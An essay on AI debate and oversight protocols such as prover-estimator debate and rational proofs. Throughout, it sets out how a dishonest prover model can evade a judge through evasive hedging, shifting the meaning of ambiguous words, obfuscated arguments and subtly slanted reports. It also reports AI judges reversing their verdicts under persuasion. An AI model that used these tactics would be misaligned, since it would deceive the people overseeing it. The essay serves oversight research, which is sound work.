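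For the last group, the researchers asked the system how likely each piece was to be the right one, and added a hedge when its belief was spread widely. Of the placements this method flagged, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all placements, so hedging at random would have worked nearly as well. Participants accepted only 49% of the correct placements that carried a hedge, while those who saw the same placements without hedges accepted 87%. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that poorly placed hedges can do more harm than good. These hedges were clearly worse than hedges on errors, but the overall difference from having no hedges wasn't statistically significant.

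People may also learn to ignore hedges they hear all the time. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked bilingual speakers whether they would rely on an AI model's answers to difficult geography questions or look them up. The same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Hedges are routine in Japanese. When the researchers had GPT-4o express its confidence in every answer, most of its Japanese answers used weak expressions such as "I think". A prover that hedges everything could therefore make its careful hedges useless too.

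### Counting hedges in political answers

Evaluations of political bias often treat hedging as a good sign. Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of opposing requests, such as arguing that the Affordable Care Act strengthens American health care and arguing that it weakens it. According to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, the test measures whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged (even-handedness), whether the model acknowledges counterarguments with words like "however" and "although", and how often it refuses. In November 2025, even-handedness scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (Fortune, 2025).

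Counting refusals separately is sensible, since a model that openly refuses isn't hedging. But whether a model should say "however" depends on the question. Someone who asks for the best case for the Affordable Care Act knows the answer will be one-sided, so leaving out counterarguments isn't dishonest. If the question is whether the law improved health care, leaving them out misleads the reader into thinking there is no serious disagreement. If someone asks how many people gained insurance under the law, the model should mention any uncertainty in the figures, but adding a "however" for balance would suggest a political dispute over a factual question.

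A total count can also hide bias. A model that adds "however" when it argues for the law but not when it argues against it could still have an ordinary total. Comparing the counts within each pair would be more informative, though an evasive model could still do well on this measure by filling both answers with caveats.

No settled standard exists for checking these scores. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 and Claude seemed to apply the same grading instructions differently, with Claude giving more weight to whether the two answers were comparable in substance and presentation.

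AI judges also change their minds about what counts as hedging. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper from Meta, had nine models grade political answers on a scale from direct to hedging, or with a simple yes or no. The researchers treated hedging as the stricter end of the scale, but acknowledged that one could argue for directness instead. When told, falsely, that three independent reviewers disagreed, the judges reversed 54% of their yes-or-no verdicts about hedging. They reversed 64% when another AI model tried to persuade them. A prover that defends its evasions as caution could easily sway such judges.

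### Questioning the prover

A judge can ask follow-up questions instead of relying on the wording of a hedge. The simplest is to ask for a probability, which is clearer than a worded hedge and can reveal doubts the model hasn't stated. In the full set of puzzle recordings, GPT-4.1 placed the right piece 53% of the time. It produced its choices with an average probability of 97%, but when Poelitz and colleagues asked separately for its beliefs, its confidence averaged 55%. Although this was close to its overall accuracy, the model was much worse at identifying its individual errors. When the researchers added look-alike pieces to the board, errors rose sharply but the model's stated uncertainty barely changed.

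In the example with 100 claims, a prover can evade by rating a claim it knows is false at 50%, the same answer an ignorant prover would give. If events later settle the claims, only 20 of the 70 it rated at 50% will prove true. This will show that the prover is badly calibrated, and a proper scoring rule will penalize each evasion. The judge still won't know which of the 70 answers were evasions without checking what the prover knew. If no event ever settles the claims, the prover won't be penalized.

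The judge can make a false 50% riskier for the prover by asking what evidence would change it. Suppose a prover says its credence in the detector would rise to 80% if the detector worked on a second model and fall to 10% if it didn't. To average 50%, the prover must think the detector has about a 57% chance of working on the second model. The judge can ask for that estimate separately and check that it matches. The judge might also be able to test the second model within a month, while the original question takes years to settle. On the question of caged hens, the judge can ask how much weight the prover would have to give a hen's suffering to change its answer.

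A capable evader can invent consistent figures, though each one is another claim that may prove false. It can also name evidence that would change its estimate but is too expensive to collect, or that it already has. The prover with the laboratory log could truthfully say that a failure on a newer model would lower its estimate, without mentioning that such a failure has already happened. The judge should therefore also ask whether the prover has seen any such evidence, because the prover would then have to openly refuse to answer or lie to hide the failure.

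Evaders can also exploit words with more than one meaning. The OpenAI team that tested debate with human debaters in 2019 illustrated this with a false claim that there are five primes up to 10. The dishonest debater says that three of them are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. It lists 2, 3 and 5 if its opponent challenges the first count, and 5 and 7 if its opponent challenges the second. It has counted 5 twice by changing what "between" means. The same thing happened in a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, where "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together.

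Requiring debaters to define their terms before they argue would prevent the trick with the primes. But nobody can foresee every word that will matter, the definitions may contain ambiguous words, and a debater that chooses its own definition of "promising" can still steer the verdict. The judge can't simply penalise ambiguity either, because an honest debater with only a few sentences to explain a difficult concept will also be ambiguous.

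The OpenAI team's solution was to let each debater cross-examine copies of its opponent that can't communicate with one another. If the opponent is an AI, a developer could restore it to an earlier point in the debate, before it knew which part of its argument would be attacked. If the copy says that 5 belongs only to the lower range, the second count is wrong. If it says that 5 belongs to both, the two counts can't simply be added. If two copies give different definitions, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The team found this promising in several practical examples. In theory, it also helps with arguments that use concepts too complicated to describe fully to the judge.

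Cross-examination catches a prover that changes its story, but not one that evades consistently. Even without communicating with each other, all copies of the prover with the laboratory log could answer "it's too early to say" and leave out the failed test.

An honest prover without a settled credence can look dishonest, because its copies may give different figures unless it states its range at the start. A hostile debater can exploit this by looking for obscure questions on which honest copies disagree. The judge should therefore check whether the differences help the prover's case. Honest uncertainty should produce some answers that hurt the prover's side, whereas a debater exploiting an ambiguous word will choose whichever meaning suits it at the time.

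## Debate protocols that score probabilities

A judge can use a proper scoring rule to reward a prover only if something settles the claim. Events may take years to settle it, but the judge can sometimes produce an outcome at once by taking a random sample or asking a person one small question. Several protocols use such outcomes to reward provers for accurate probabilities rather than for winning arguments.

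Paying only the winner encourages debaters to exaggerate, so the OpenAI team that tested debate with human debaters switched to scoring their stated probabilities with a logarithmic rule.

### Counts that the judge can only sample

Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, study a single prover that simply wants the largest payment it can get. Their main example is counting the ways to make a logical formula true, which is like counting the settings of a panel of switches that light a lamp. With 50 switches there are about a quadrillion settings. The prover can count the ones that work, but the judge can only try a few. The protocol is short:

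1. The prover states how many settings light the lamp. Dividing by the total number of settings gives a fraction, q.
2. The judge tosses a coin for each switch, sets the panel accordingly and looks at the lamp.
3. The judge pays 2 − 2(1 − q)² if the lamp lights and 2 − 2q² if it doesn't.

This payment is 2 minus twice the Brier penalty for predicting that the lamp will light with probability q, so the prover's expected payment is highest when q is the true fraction of settings that light the lamp. Any other q lowers the expected payment by twice the square of the error. If 30% of the settings light the lamp, the expected payment is 1.58 for answering 30% and 1.50 for answering 50%.

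The judge never verifies the count, and one look at the lamp gives almost no evidence of whether it is right. The judge trusts the count only because a wrong one would pay the prover less. This method works for any problem that asks how many solutions exist, as long as each solution is easy to check. Azar and Micali also show that a single message of this kind can settle questions that an ordinary one-message proof can't, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory.

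The Brier rule gives only a weak incentive against small lies, though, and here that incentive can be negligible. If the payments are in dollars, a prover whose count is off by one setting loses about 10⁻³⁰ dollars on average, so it has little reason to count exactly. The scheme also assumes that the prover knows the answer. A prover that can't count the settings does best by stating its honest estimate, which may be wrong.

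A prover that answers a series of questions might lie now to get more profitable questions later. Azar and Micali prevent this by shrinking the later payments until their total is less than the least the prover could lose by lying now. With 50 switches, the second payment is about 10⁻³⁰ times the size of the first.

### Debate with random human answers

The share of people who would call a study flawed is also something that a judge can sample. In the caffeine example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a prover estimated this share at 75%, its opponent objected, and a group of raters settled the matter. Their full protocol handles every step of a plan in this way, whether the step is mechanical or calls for judgement. Each step has a yes-or-no result:

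1. The prover states the probability that the next result is yes, given the results so far.
2. The two debaters draw the result at random, using that probability. To stop either of them from rigging the draw, each supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop any whole part. If either number is random, so is the total.
3. The opponent can object to the stated probability. The judge then samples the step many times, asking people if it is a judgement call. The prover loses if its probability differs from the observed frequency by more than a set tolerance, and otherwise wins.
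4. If the opponent never objects, the result of the last step is the verdict.

An honest prover states how often people would say yes, which may differ from its own opinion. A prover that is certain a study is flawed must still say 75% if it expects a quarter of people to miss the flaw. It gains nothing by misstating the figure, because the opponent can object at any step and sampling will expose the error.

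The protocol needs some tolerance because even honest estimates and large samples are slightly off, but many small errors can add up. Suppose a plan contains 100 judgement calls and succeeds only if every answer is yes. If each answer has a 99% chance of being yes, the plan succeeds 37% of the time. If the prover understates each figure as 98%, the estimated chance of success drops to 13%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this effect with a number K. If each step's probability changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final result must change by at most K times that amount. In the plan with 100 judgement calls, a change of one percentage point moved the result by 23 points, so K is at least 23. The tolerance is 1/(4d), where d is 150K rounded up. Errors small enough to escape objection then change the probability of the final result by less than one percentage point.

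Even if K is 1, the tolerance is only 0.17 percentage points, and the judge needs about 20 million answers to settle one objection. The constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version would need much looser ones. But the number of answers also grows with the square of K, so for a plan with T steps, the protocol takes less human effort than asking people about every step only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

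The guarantee also depends on how often the result would be yes if people answered every question in the plan. If it would be yes more than two-thirds of the time, an honest prover wins with probability at least 3/5. If it would be yes less than a third of the time, a dishonest prover wins against an honest opponent with probability at most 2/5. The guarantee doesn't cover frequencies in between.

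### Slanted reports that still win

A prover can misuse the tolerance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The prover can win honestly, but it also aims to draw attention to whether neglected maintenance caused the damage, which the judge didn't ask about.

In the mathematical version, the prover raises every probability by a small amount if the hidden claim is true and lowers it by the same amount if the claim is false. If this shift is below 1/(16d), an honest opponent will almost never object. The prover's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what it would be without the shift. But the shift affects the results the judge reads, and the information they contain about the hidden claim grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift.

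With the strict tolerance for K = 1, the slant must stay below 0.04 percentage points, so the prover would need millions of steps to reveal much. A practical version would be easier to exploit. If judges had only a few hundred raters per objection, they might have to tolerate slants of five percentage points, and the prover could then reveal as much in a few hundred steps.

Holland and colleagues measure how much the judge could learn about a true fact. They point out that a prover could instead aim to distort the judge's beliefs, but they don't prove that it can use the same method to plant a false belief. A prover that emphasised maintenance failures to blame an innocent contractor would leave a false impression that it could foresee. The prover would be dishonest even though the bridge is unsafe and the verdict is correct.

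Their partial remedy lets the opponent challenge the prover's average error over the last W steps, which the judge compares with a tolerance that shrinks with the square root of W. A prover with no slant still wins with probability at least 3/5, while one that keeps up a slant of at least 1/(d√W) wins with probability at most 1/150. Catching even the largest slants that otherwise go unnoticed requires W to be at least 256, so the judge has to check hundreds of steps instead of one. The check also covers only the average error, so a prover could slant half its reports upwards and half downwards, in a pattern that still carries information, and keep the average close to zero.

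### Obfuscated arguments

In the protocol with random human answers, the opponent follows every step, so it can find a bad one. When an argument is too long for that, debaters explore only one branch, as in the holiday debate. A dishonest prover can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which both debaters know contains a flaw but neither can feasibly find it.

The standard example uses a large number that is the product of two different secret primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them can take an impractical amount of computation. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the number is prime. It needs to rule out only factors up to the number's square root, so it divides that range into ten parts and makes a separate subclaim for each part that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these subclaims is false, and neither debater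 knows which.

In an ordinary debate, the opponent has to choose one of ten parts to attack, and it has a one in ten chance of choosing the part that contains the error. If it does, the prover divides that part into ten again. After three rounds, the opponent has a one in a thousand chance of having chosen correctly every time. Otherwise it ends up disputing a true claim and loses.

The opponent could say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a long, correct argument. The two cases look almost alike to the judge, because in both, every step that anyone checks seems fine and the debaters disagree about whether the whole argument is sound.

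In this example, the judge might learn to distrust arguments that require searching for factors. The OpenAI team found the problem harder to avoid in debates about physics. As far as the team could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, and these arguments looked like honest ones.

A prover can also use a general method to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement X that nobody can settle and that has a 50% chance of being true, then asserts two subclaims, "X" and "if X, then F". The first subclaim is false if X is false, and the second is false if X is true. The opponent knows that one of them is wrong but can only guess which. The prover can defend each subclaim in the same way, until any single statement is almost certainly true.

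### The rules of prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, present a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The opponent, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the first version's main theorem and changed some of the rules, which are now as follows:

1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes. The prover receives an opening payment, which is larger on average the more probable the estimator considers its answer.
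2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It also breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false. An agreed aggregator, such as "all must hold", then gives a result for the main claim, 1 for true or 0 for false. If the prover said "too low", it receives this result minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it receives the reverse, and if it said "about right", it receives nothing.
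5. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the main claim of the next round.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

The prover and the estimator play a zero-sum game. Before the final check, a copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for the person to judge, so the prover can't invent evidence to suit the dispute.

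In this protocol, the payments grow by a factor of ρ each round, whereas Azar and Micali's shrink over time. The factor ρ measures how far small errors in the subclaims can shift the conclusion. Because later payments are larger, an honest debater can recover everything it lost earlier when its opponent's lie is exposed.

### When the prover lies

Take the ten ranges again, and suppose that the final human check comes next. The estimator doesn't know which range contains the factor, so it gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9. The prover picks one and says that 0.9 is too low. If the subclaim is true, the prover gains 0.1, and if it is false, the prover loses 0.9. It therefore expects

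0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also gives an expected payment of zero. Falsely claiming that the number is prime earns nothing at the start either, because the estimator has run the fast test and gives that claim a probability of zero. The prover therefore gains nothing by obfuscating, even though nobody has found the flaw.

The estimator has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims, because ten separate probabilities don't determine how likely it is that all ten are true. If it treated the subclaims as independent, it would imply a 35% chance that all ten are true, despite having said that the number can't be prime. The prover could then say that zero was too low and expect to collect 0.35, before the payment is scaled for the round. To avoid this, the estimator says that exactly one subclaim is false, which agrees with its earlier answer, and that each is equally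 likely to be the false one.

This works only if the prover knows no more than the estimator. A prover that knew where the factor was could choose that range, say that 0.9 was too high and gain 0.9 every time. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, Irving replied that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that the estimator should be able to see the prover's reasoning or context. The guarantee fails if the prover is much stronger than the estimator.

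The rules don't reward an estimator for revealing more than the prover knows. If the estimator had secretly found the factor, it could still assign each subclaim a probability of 0.9 without penalty. The guarantee therefore applies to the prover's answer to the original question, and a judge shouldn't treat the estimator's probabilities as honest forecasts.

### When the estimator lies

Now suppose that the prover is right and the estimator tries to deprive it of its reward. Take a true claim that depends on two subclaims, both of which must hold, with one round before the human check. Here ρ is 2. The opening payment is worth up to 1/4, the consistency check up to 1/2 and the human check up to 1. The prover always chooses the subclaim on which the estimator is furthest from the truth. These are its expected payments:

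| What the estimator does | Opening payment | Consistency check | Human check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 100% for the claim and both subclaims | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 40% for the claim, then 100% for both subclaims | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Says 40% for the claim, then 70% for each subclaim | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The estimator saves 0.15 on the opening payment by saying 40%. If it then tells the truth about the subclaims, its figures are inconsistent and the prover collects 0.30. It can stay consistent by saying that each subclaim has a 30% chance of being the false one, but then the human check exposes the lie. Either way, the lie costs the estimator 0.15 overall, so it does best to admit that the prover is right.

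### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose a debate has d rounds before the human check, and let V be the prover's expected total payment. The theorem has two parts.

- Completeness: suppose that an honest prover can correctly answer every subclaim it uses, and that its arguments are stable enough for the chosen ρ. Then V ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1), however much computing power the estimator has.
- Soundness: for any prover that answers a fraction c of the questions correctly, some estimator keeps V, averaged over the questions, to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here η is a margin that can be as small as the developer likes, at a cost in computation.

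With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an honest prover earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. A prover that is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.0031 plus the margin. So if the margin is small enough, a prover earns more by being right more often.

The conditions on the honest prover matter only for completeness. If a prover makes an unstable argument, or uses subclaims that it can't answer, soundness still holds and the prover still gains nothing by lying. But a prover that has only such arguments for a correct answer may not earn its reward. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety. A developer can check whether training has worked from the prover's average reward, because a prover that is often wrong can't average 1/ρ^(d+1) against a good estimator.

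Soundness requires only that the prover can't distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth. This means that no test that uses a few calls to the prover can tell, on average over many questions, the true answers from answers drawn at random from those probabilities. The probabilities can still be wrong, as in the ten-range example, where every subclaim gets 0.9 though nine are certainly true and one is certainly false. But the estimator has to be calibrated on whichever claims the prover singles out. An ignorant weather forecaster who says 50% every day fails this requirement once a better-informed rival picks the days to check.

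The proof constructs such an estimator by repeated correction, starting with the same probability for every combination of answers. As long as some test can tell the estimates from the truth, another correction shifts them to remove the difference that the test detected. With q subclaims per round, this process must end after a number of corrections proportional to 2^q/δ², where δ is the largest difference that a test may still detect.

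The size of the resulting estimator, counting each call to the prover as one operation, is proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question. With four subclaims, the factor 2^(3q) is 4,096. With ten, it is about a billion, because the estimator has to keep track of every combination of answers. Each round can therefore have only a few subclaims. The margin is also expensive, since it must be small compared with payments such as 1/256, and halving it makes the estimator four times as large.

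Nobody can carry out the construction, because each correction uses the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable estimator of limited size exists, but a developer would have to hope that training finds one.

The theorem also guarantees little about any single debate, because the estimator's probabilities match the truth only on average. A lying prover may be lucky on a particular question. Li and colleagues have since designed a protocol with a guarantee for each question.

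The order of training also matters. The prover first commits to a strategy, and the estimator then learns the best response to it, which economists call a Stackelberg game. In practice, the developer would update the estimator several times for each update to the prover. If the estimator falls behind, the prover can earn rewards by exploiting mistakes that a well-trained estimator wouldn't make.

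When training reaches such an equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε. For 95% accuracy, ε has to be 1%. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the prover must then have answerable subclaims on all but about 0.004% of questions, and the same limit applies to stable arguments. A set of hard research questions is unlikely to meet that standard.

### Whether obfuscation is still a problem

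Beth Barnes, who ran the OpenAI debate experiments with Paul Christiano, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But she didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and she found the paper's original title, about avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading.

Barnes objected that the difficulty for a judge is to avoid being fooled without also rejecting long, honest arguments. Soundness alone is easy, because the judge can reject every argument that might be obfuscated. Prover-estimator debate can reward an honest prover only if the prover has a stable argument, and Barnes said the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano originally gave.

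She pointed out that the first version's definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The revision allows more accumulation but reduces the payment guaranteed to an honest prover. If ten subclaims must all hold, ρ is 10, and the guaranteed payment after three rounds falls to 1/10,000.

Irving agreed with her comment. He and Brown-Cohen had already written that they hadn't settled whether most questions have stable arguments. They had proved that such arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but it isn't known how often this happens in practice. The revision suggests that a computer could check mathematical subclaims as formal proofs, while prover-estimator debate handles claims that rest on a lot of noisy evidence.

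Barnes saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because debaters can usually support what they know with a short, stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, someone might find a protocol that recognises when the debaters could easily locate a flaw if there were one. That would let a judge trust some long arguments that aren't stable.

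Barnes is right that the protocol leaves the original problem largely unsolved. It is still progress, because an ordinary debate can reward obfuscation, while under this protocol a lying prover gains almost nothing against a good enough estimator. For a developer worried about deception, rewarding a bad argument is much worse than sometimes failing to reward a good one.

The human check is another weak point. A reader of the post, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if people rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. The prover could choose and word its subclaims so that people's verdicts contradicted one another, and the estimator would lose either by disagreeing with people or by being inconsistent. Irving replied that biased judges would spoil the result even if they examined every branch of the argument, so the protocol can't be expected to fix this alone. He was particularly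 concerned about research on AI safety, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

### Claims that are neither true nor false

All of these theorems assume that each claim is either true or false, or that each person's answer is either yes or no. In prover-estimator debate, for example, every subclaim is true or false, and a probability of 0.9 expresses the estimator's uncertainty about which it is.

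The prover's own answer must also be yes or no. A prover that gives the lie-detection project a 25% chance of success can't say so when asked whether the project will succeed. It could defend the claim that the chance is between 20% and 30%, but the debaters and the judge would first have to agree on what makes such a claim true. They could use the success rate of similar projects, but people can reasonably disagree about which projects are similar.

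A vague claim fits even less well. Suppose the last subclaim is that a pilot study was promising, and the study is borderline. The final checker has to say yes or no, so the estimator does best by stating the probability of a yes. Letting the checker answer "half true" would solve this problem for the final score, because an estimate of 0.5 would match a verdict of 0.5. But in the earlier rounds, the random draw makes every subclaim wholly true or wholly false, and the aggregator can't use any value in between.

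The protocol with random human answers comes closest to allowing for disagreement, since its probabilities describe how people's answers vary. But its guarantee applies only if the whole plan would give the same result more than two-thirds of the time. If people were evenly split on whether to ban cages for hens, the protocol could return either verdict, even when both debaters are honest.

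## Unstable arguments and correlated evidence

In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover may earn almost nothing for a correct argument if the conclusion depends on many small judgements. Suppose a prover correctly claims that a research report is sound, which requires all 100 of its judgement calls to be right. The estimator can reply that exactly one call is wrong but that it doesn't know which. It can then consistently give each call a 99% chance of being right and the report no chance of being sound. The prover can contest only one call. When a person confirms that the call was right, the prover gains just 0.01, because the estimator was off by one percentage point on that call, even though it was completely wrong about the report.

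A dishonest prover whose report has one hidden flaw could get exactly the same estimates. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the full paper on the protocol, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) accept that the protocol can't tell true claims from false ones when the arguments are this unstable, so it rejects both. An honest prover needs only one stable argument for its answer, and training should teach it to look for one.

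### Measuring stability

Stability is defined by replacing the correct answers to all of an argument's subclaims with random answers, each wrong with probability at most ε. The errors may be correlated in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

In the research report, each estimate was off by 1% and the conclusion by 100%, so ρ is 100.

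Li and colleagues calculate ρ for an argument by majority. Suppose everyone agrees that a statistical assumption is justified if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Each paper then provides one subclaim. If two-thirds of the papers support the assumption, overturning the majority takes errors in at least a sixth of all papers, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single error overturns the majority.

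| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, 66 of 99 papers in favour | 17 | 3.9 |
| Majority rule, 50 of 99 papers in favour | 1 | 50 |
| All 100 subclaims must hold | 1 | 100 |
| One subclaim decides everything | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the whole argument depends on one subclaim, so if that subclaim has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion does too.

### A debate without probabilities

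Li and colleagues use this measure in a new protocol:

1. The prover answers the question, splits its claim into subclaims and says whether each one is true or false. It loses if the agreed aggregator doesn't turn these answers into its answer to the main claim.
2. The opponent calculates ρ for the argument. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, and the prover defends its answer to that subclaim in the same way.
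4. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the remaining claim. The prover wins if the person agrees with its answer.

Suppose the prover claims that 66 of 99 papers support the assumption, when in fact most don't. Then at least 17 of those 66 papers must be incorrect or unsupportive. An opponent that can't tell which ones they are can still pick one of the 66 at random and have at least about a 26% chance of finding a false subclaim.

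For other arguments, the opponent gives each subclaim a weight, such that any set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. It chooses the weights with the smallest overall total, ρ, then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the prover is lying about the main claim, its false subclaims must together weigh at least 1, so the opponent has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

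The same thing happens at each level, so over d levels the chance of catching the lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, it is 1 in 64, so about 300 debates would catch the lie with 99% probability. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking every final claim instead would mean checking nearly a million. With ρ = 50, the chance in each debate falls to 1 in 125,000, and most of the saving disappears.

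The protocol also handles the obfuscated argument that a number has no factors in any of ten ranges. All ten subclaims must hold, so ρ is 10, and the prover loses immediately if the limit is 4.

Honesty is a dominant strategy here, meaning it works whatever the other side does. If the prover is right, has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim, it only has to defend true statements, so the opponent can't beat it. If the prover is wrong, picking subclaims at random gives the opponent the same guaranteed chance of catching the prover, however the prover argues. The opponent doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, though if it did, it could pick that one directly. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the estimator has to learn a response to one particular prover, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions.

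Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking people questions. If every step of the best available argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the final questions are all different, a judge needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions to be right with probability 1 − ε, where d is the number of levels in the argument. For 99% reliability with ρ = 4 and three levels, the minimum is 63 questions, compared with about 300 in the repeated debates. The bound holds even if the judge sees the whole tree of subclaims and has an honest opponent's help. A judge who asks fewer questions will probably miss a set of answers that would reverse the conclusion. A better protocol would have to use knowledge of how human judgement works, and Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" behind human judgement.

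This protocol gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate, but no one reports a probability anymore. The opponent's random picks depend on the structure of the argument, not on the opponent's beliefs. A prover with 80% credence in a subclaim still has to call it true or false. Honesty therefore again means giving the right answer, as it did for the two servers.

A prover that is sincerely unsure can do badly under these rules. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a liar may lose only one debate in 64, or 1.6%. An honest prover that is wrong about 2% of the final claims could lose more often than the liar, and so could a prover that is always right if the person makes mistakes in 2% of the final checks.

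### Whether to distrust sensitive arguments

Li and colleagues consider their limit on ρ natural for questions that involve fuzzy judgement. They write that "one should be very suspicious" of an argument that is highly sensitive to individual pieces of evidence and needs such judgement at every step.

The majority example supports them. Suppose a careful reader misjudges 5% of the papers at random. A result of 66 to 33 will almost never reverse, but a result of 50 to 49 will reverse about 41% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that scientists already take a similar precaution. When researchers combine the results of many studies, they often repeat the analysis leaving out one study at a time, to see whether the conclusion depends on any one of them.

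But an argument can depend on a single piece of evidence and still be good. Suppose a lie detector did well in twenty tests, and then a log shows that its developers had trained it on the test answers. The log alone is enough to show that the twenty results are worthless, and interpreting it may take some judgement. This argument seems doubtful by Li and colleagues' wording, but not by their mathematics, because ρ is 1. ρ is roughly the number of places where a decisive error could be, so here the judge knows exactly where to look.

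In safety assessments, this makes an objection much easier to defend than an all-clear. To show that an AI system has a dangerous behaviour, a prover can point to one example, so ρ is 1. To show that the system has none of 50 dangerous behaviours, the prover needs all 50 subclaims to hold, so ρ is 50. A cautious developer may like this asymmetry, but any developer who wants to release a system eventually needs an all-clear.

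Sensitivity also matters less when the steps are reliable. A proof with 100 steps has ρ = 100, but if a computer checks each step with a one in a million chance of error, the conclusion has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. A majority argument with ρ = 4 could be wrong up to 40% of the time if each judgement has a 10% chance of error. A judge who is worried about mistakes should therefore look at ρ × ε, where ε is the chance of error in each step or judgement, rather than ρ alone. The protocol limits ρ in both cases because even a perfect judge may have trouble finding one false step a prover has hidden among a hundred.

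Finally, the evidence is sometimes close. If 50 of 99 papers support an assumption, "yes" is the correct answer under majority rule, but an honest prover can't defend it within a reasonable limit. It could defend the claim that between 40 and 59 of the papers do, for which ρ is only about 9. This is also a better answer, because the judge learns from it that the evidence is almost evenly split. But the protocol starts from a fixed yes-or-no question, so somebody has to ask for the range.

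So I would keep the premise as a rule for when to ask for more evidence, not as a test of whether an argument is sound.

### Ten papers and a shared method

Counting papers also doesn't account for what they have in common. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols can't recombine subclaims when the answers are probabilities and the uncertainties are correlated. AI-written research papers may share errors because the same model wrote them, their reviewers have the same biases, or they rest on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system isn't covertly pursuing its own aims, but all rely on one theory of how such systems behave.

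They give no figures, but an example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is safe, every paper about it will be reassuring. If it is unsafe, each paper has a one in three chance of being reassuring. Suppose also that there are ten papers and all of them are reassuring.

If the papers are independent, an unsafe system would get ten reassuring results with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. The chance that the system is unsafe is then about 1 in 59,000.

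Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the papers share a method that always reassures. An unsafe system would get ten reassuring results with probability

0.2 + 0.8 × (1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.2.

The chance that it is unsafe is therefore 0.2/1.2, or about 1 in 6.

| Reassuring papers | Chance it is unsafe, if independent | Chance it is unsafe, with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 32% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 19% |
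| 10 | 0.002% | 17% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 17% |

After the first few papers, more papers that could share the same flaw hardly help. Ninety more would leave the chance at about 1 in 6, while one equally informative paper that couldn't share the flaw would reduce it to 1 in 16.

Checking the papers one at a time won't reveal the problem. Allowing for the possible flaw, each paper has a 47% chance of indicating that the system is safe when it is unsafe. A judge who knew this figure exactly but treated the papers as independent would still estimate the chance that the system is unsafe at about 1 in 2,000.

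*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum post about an earlier version of prover-estimator debate, makes a similar point about majority votes. If the errors in any two pieces of evidence have a correlation of r, averaging any number of pieces reduces error no more than averaging 1/r independent ones would. At a correlation of 0.01, averaging a million papers is no better than averaging 100 independent ones.

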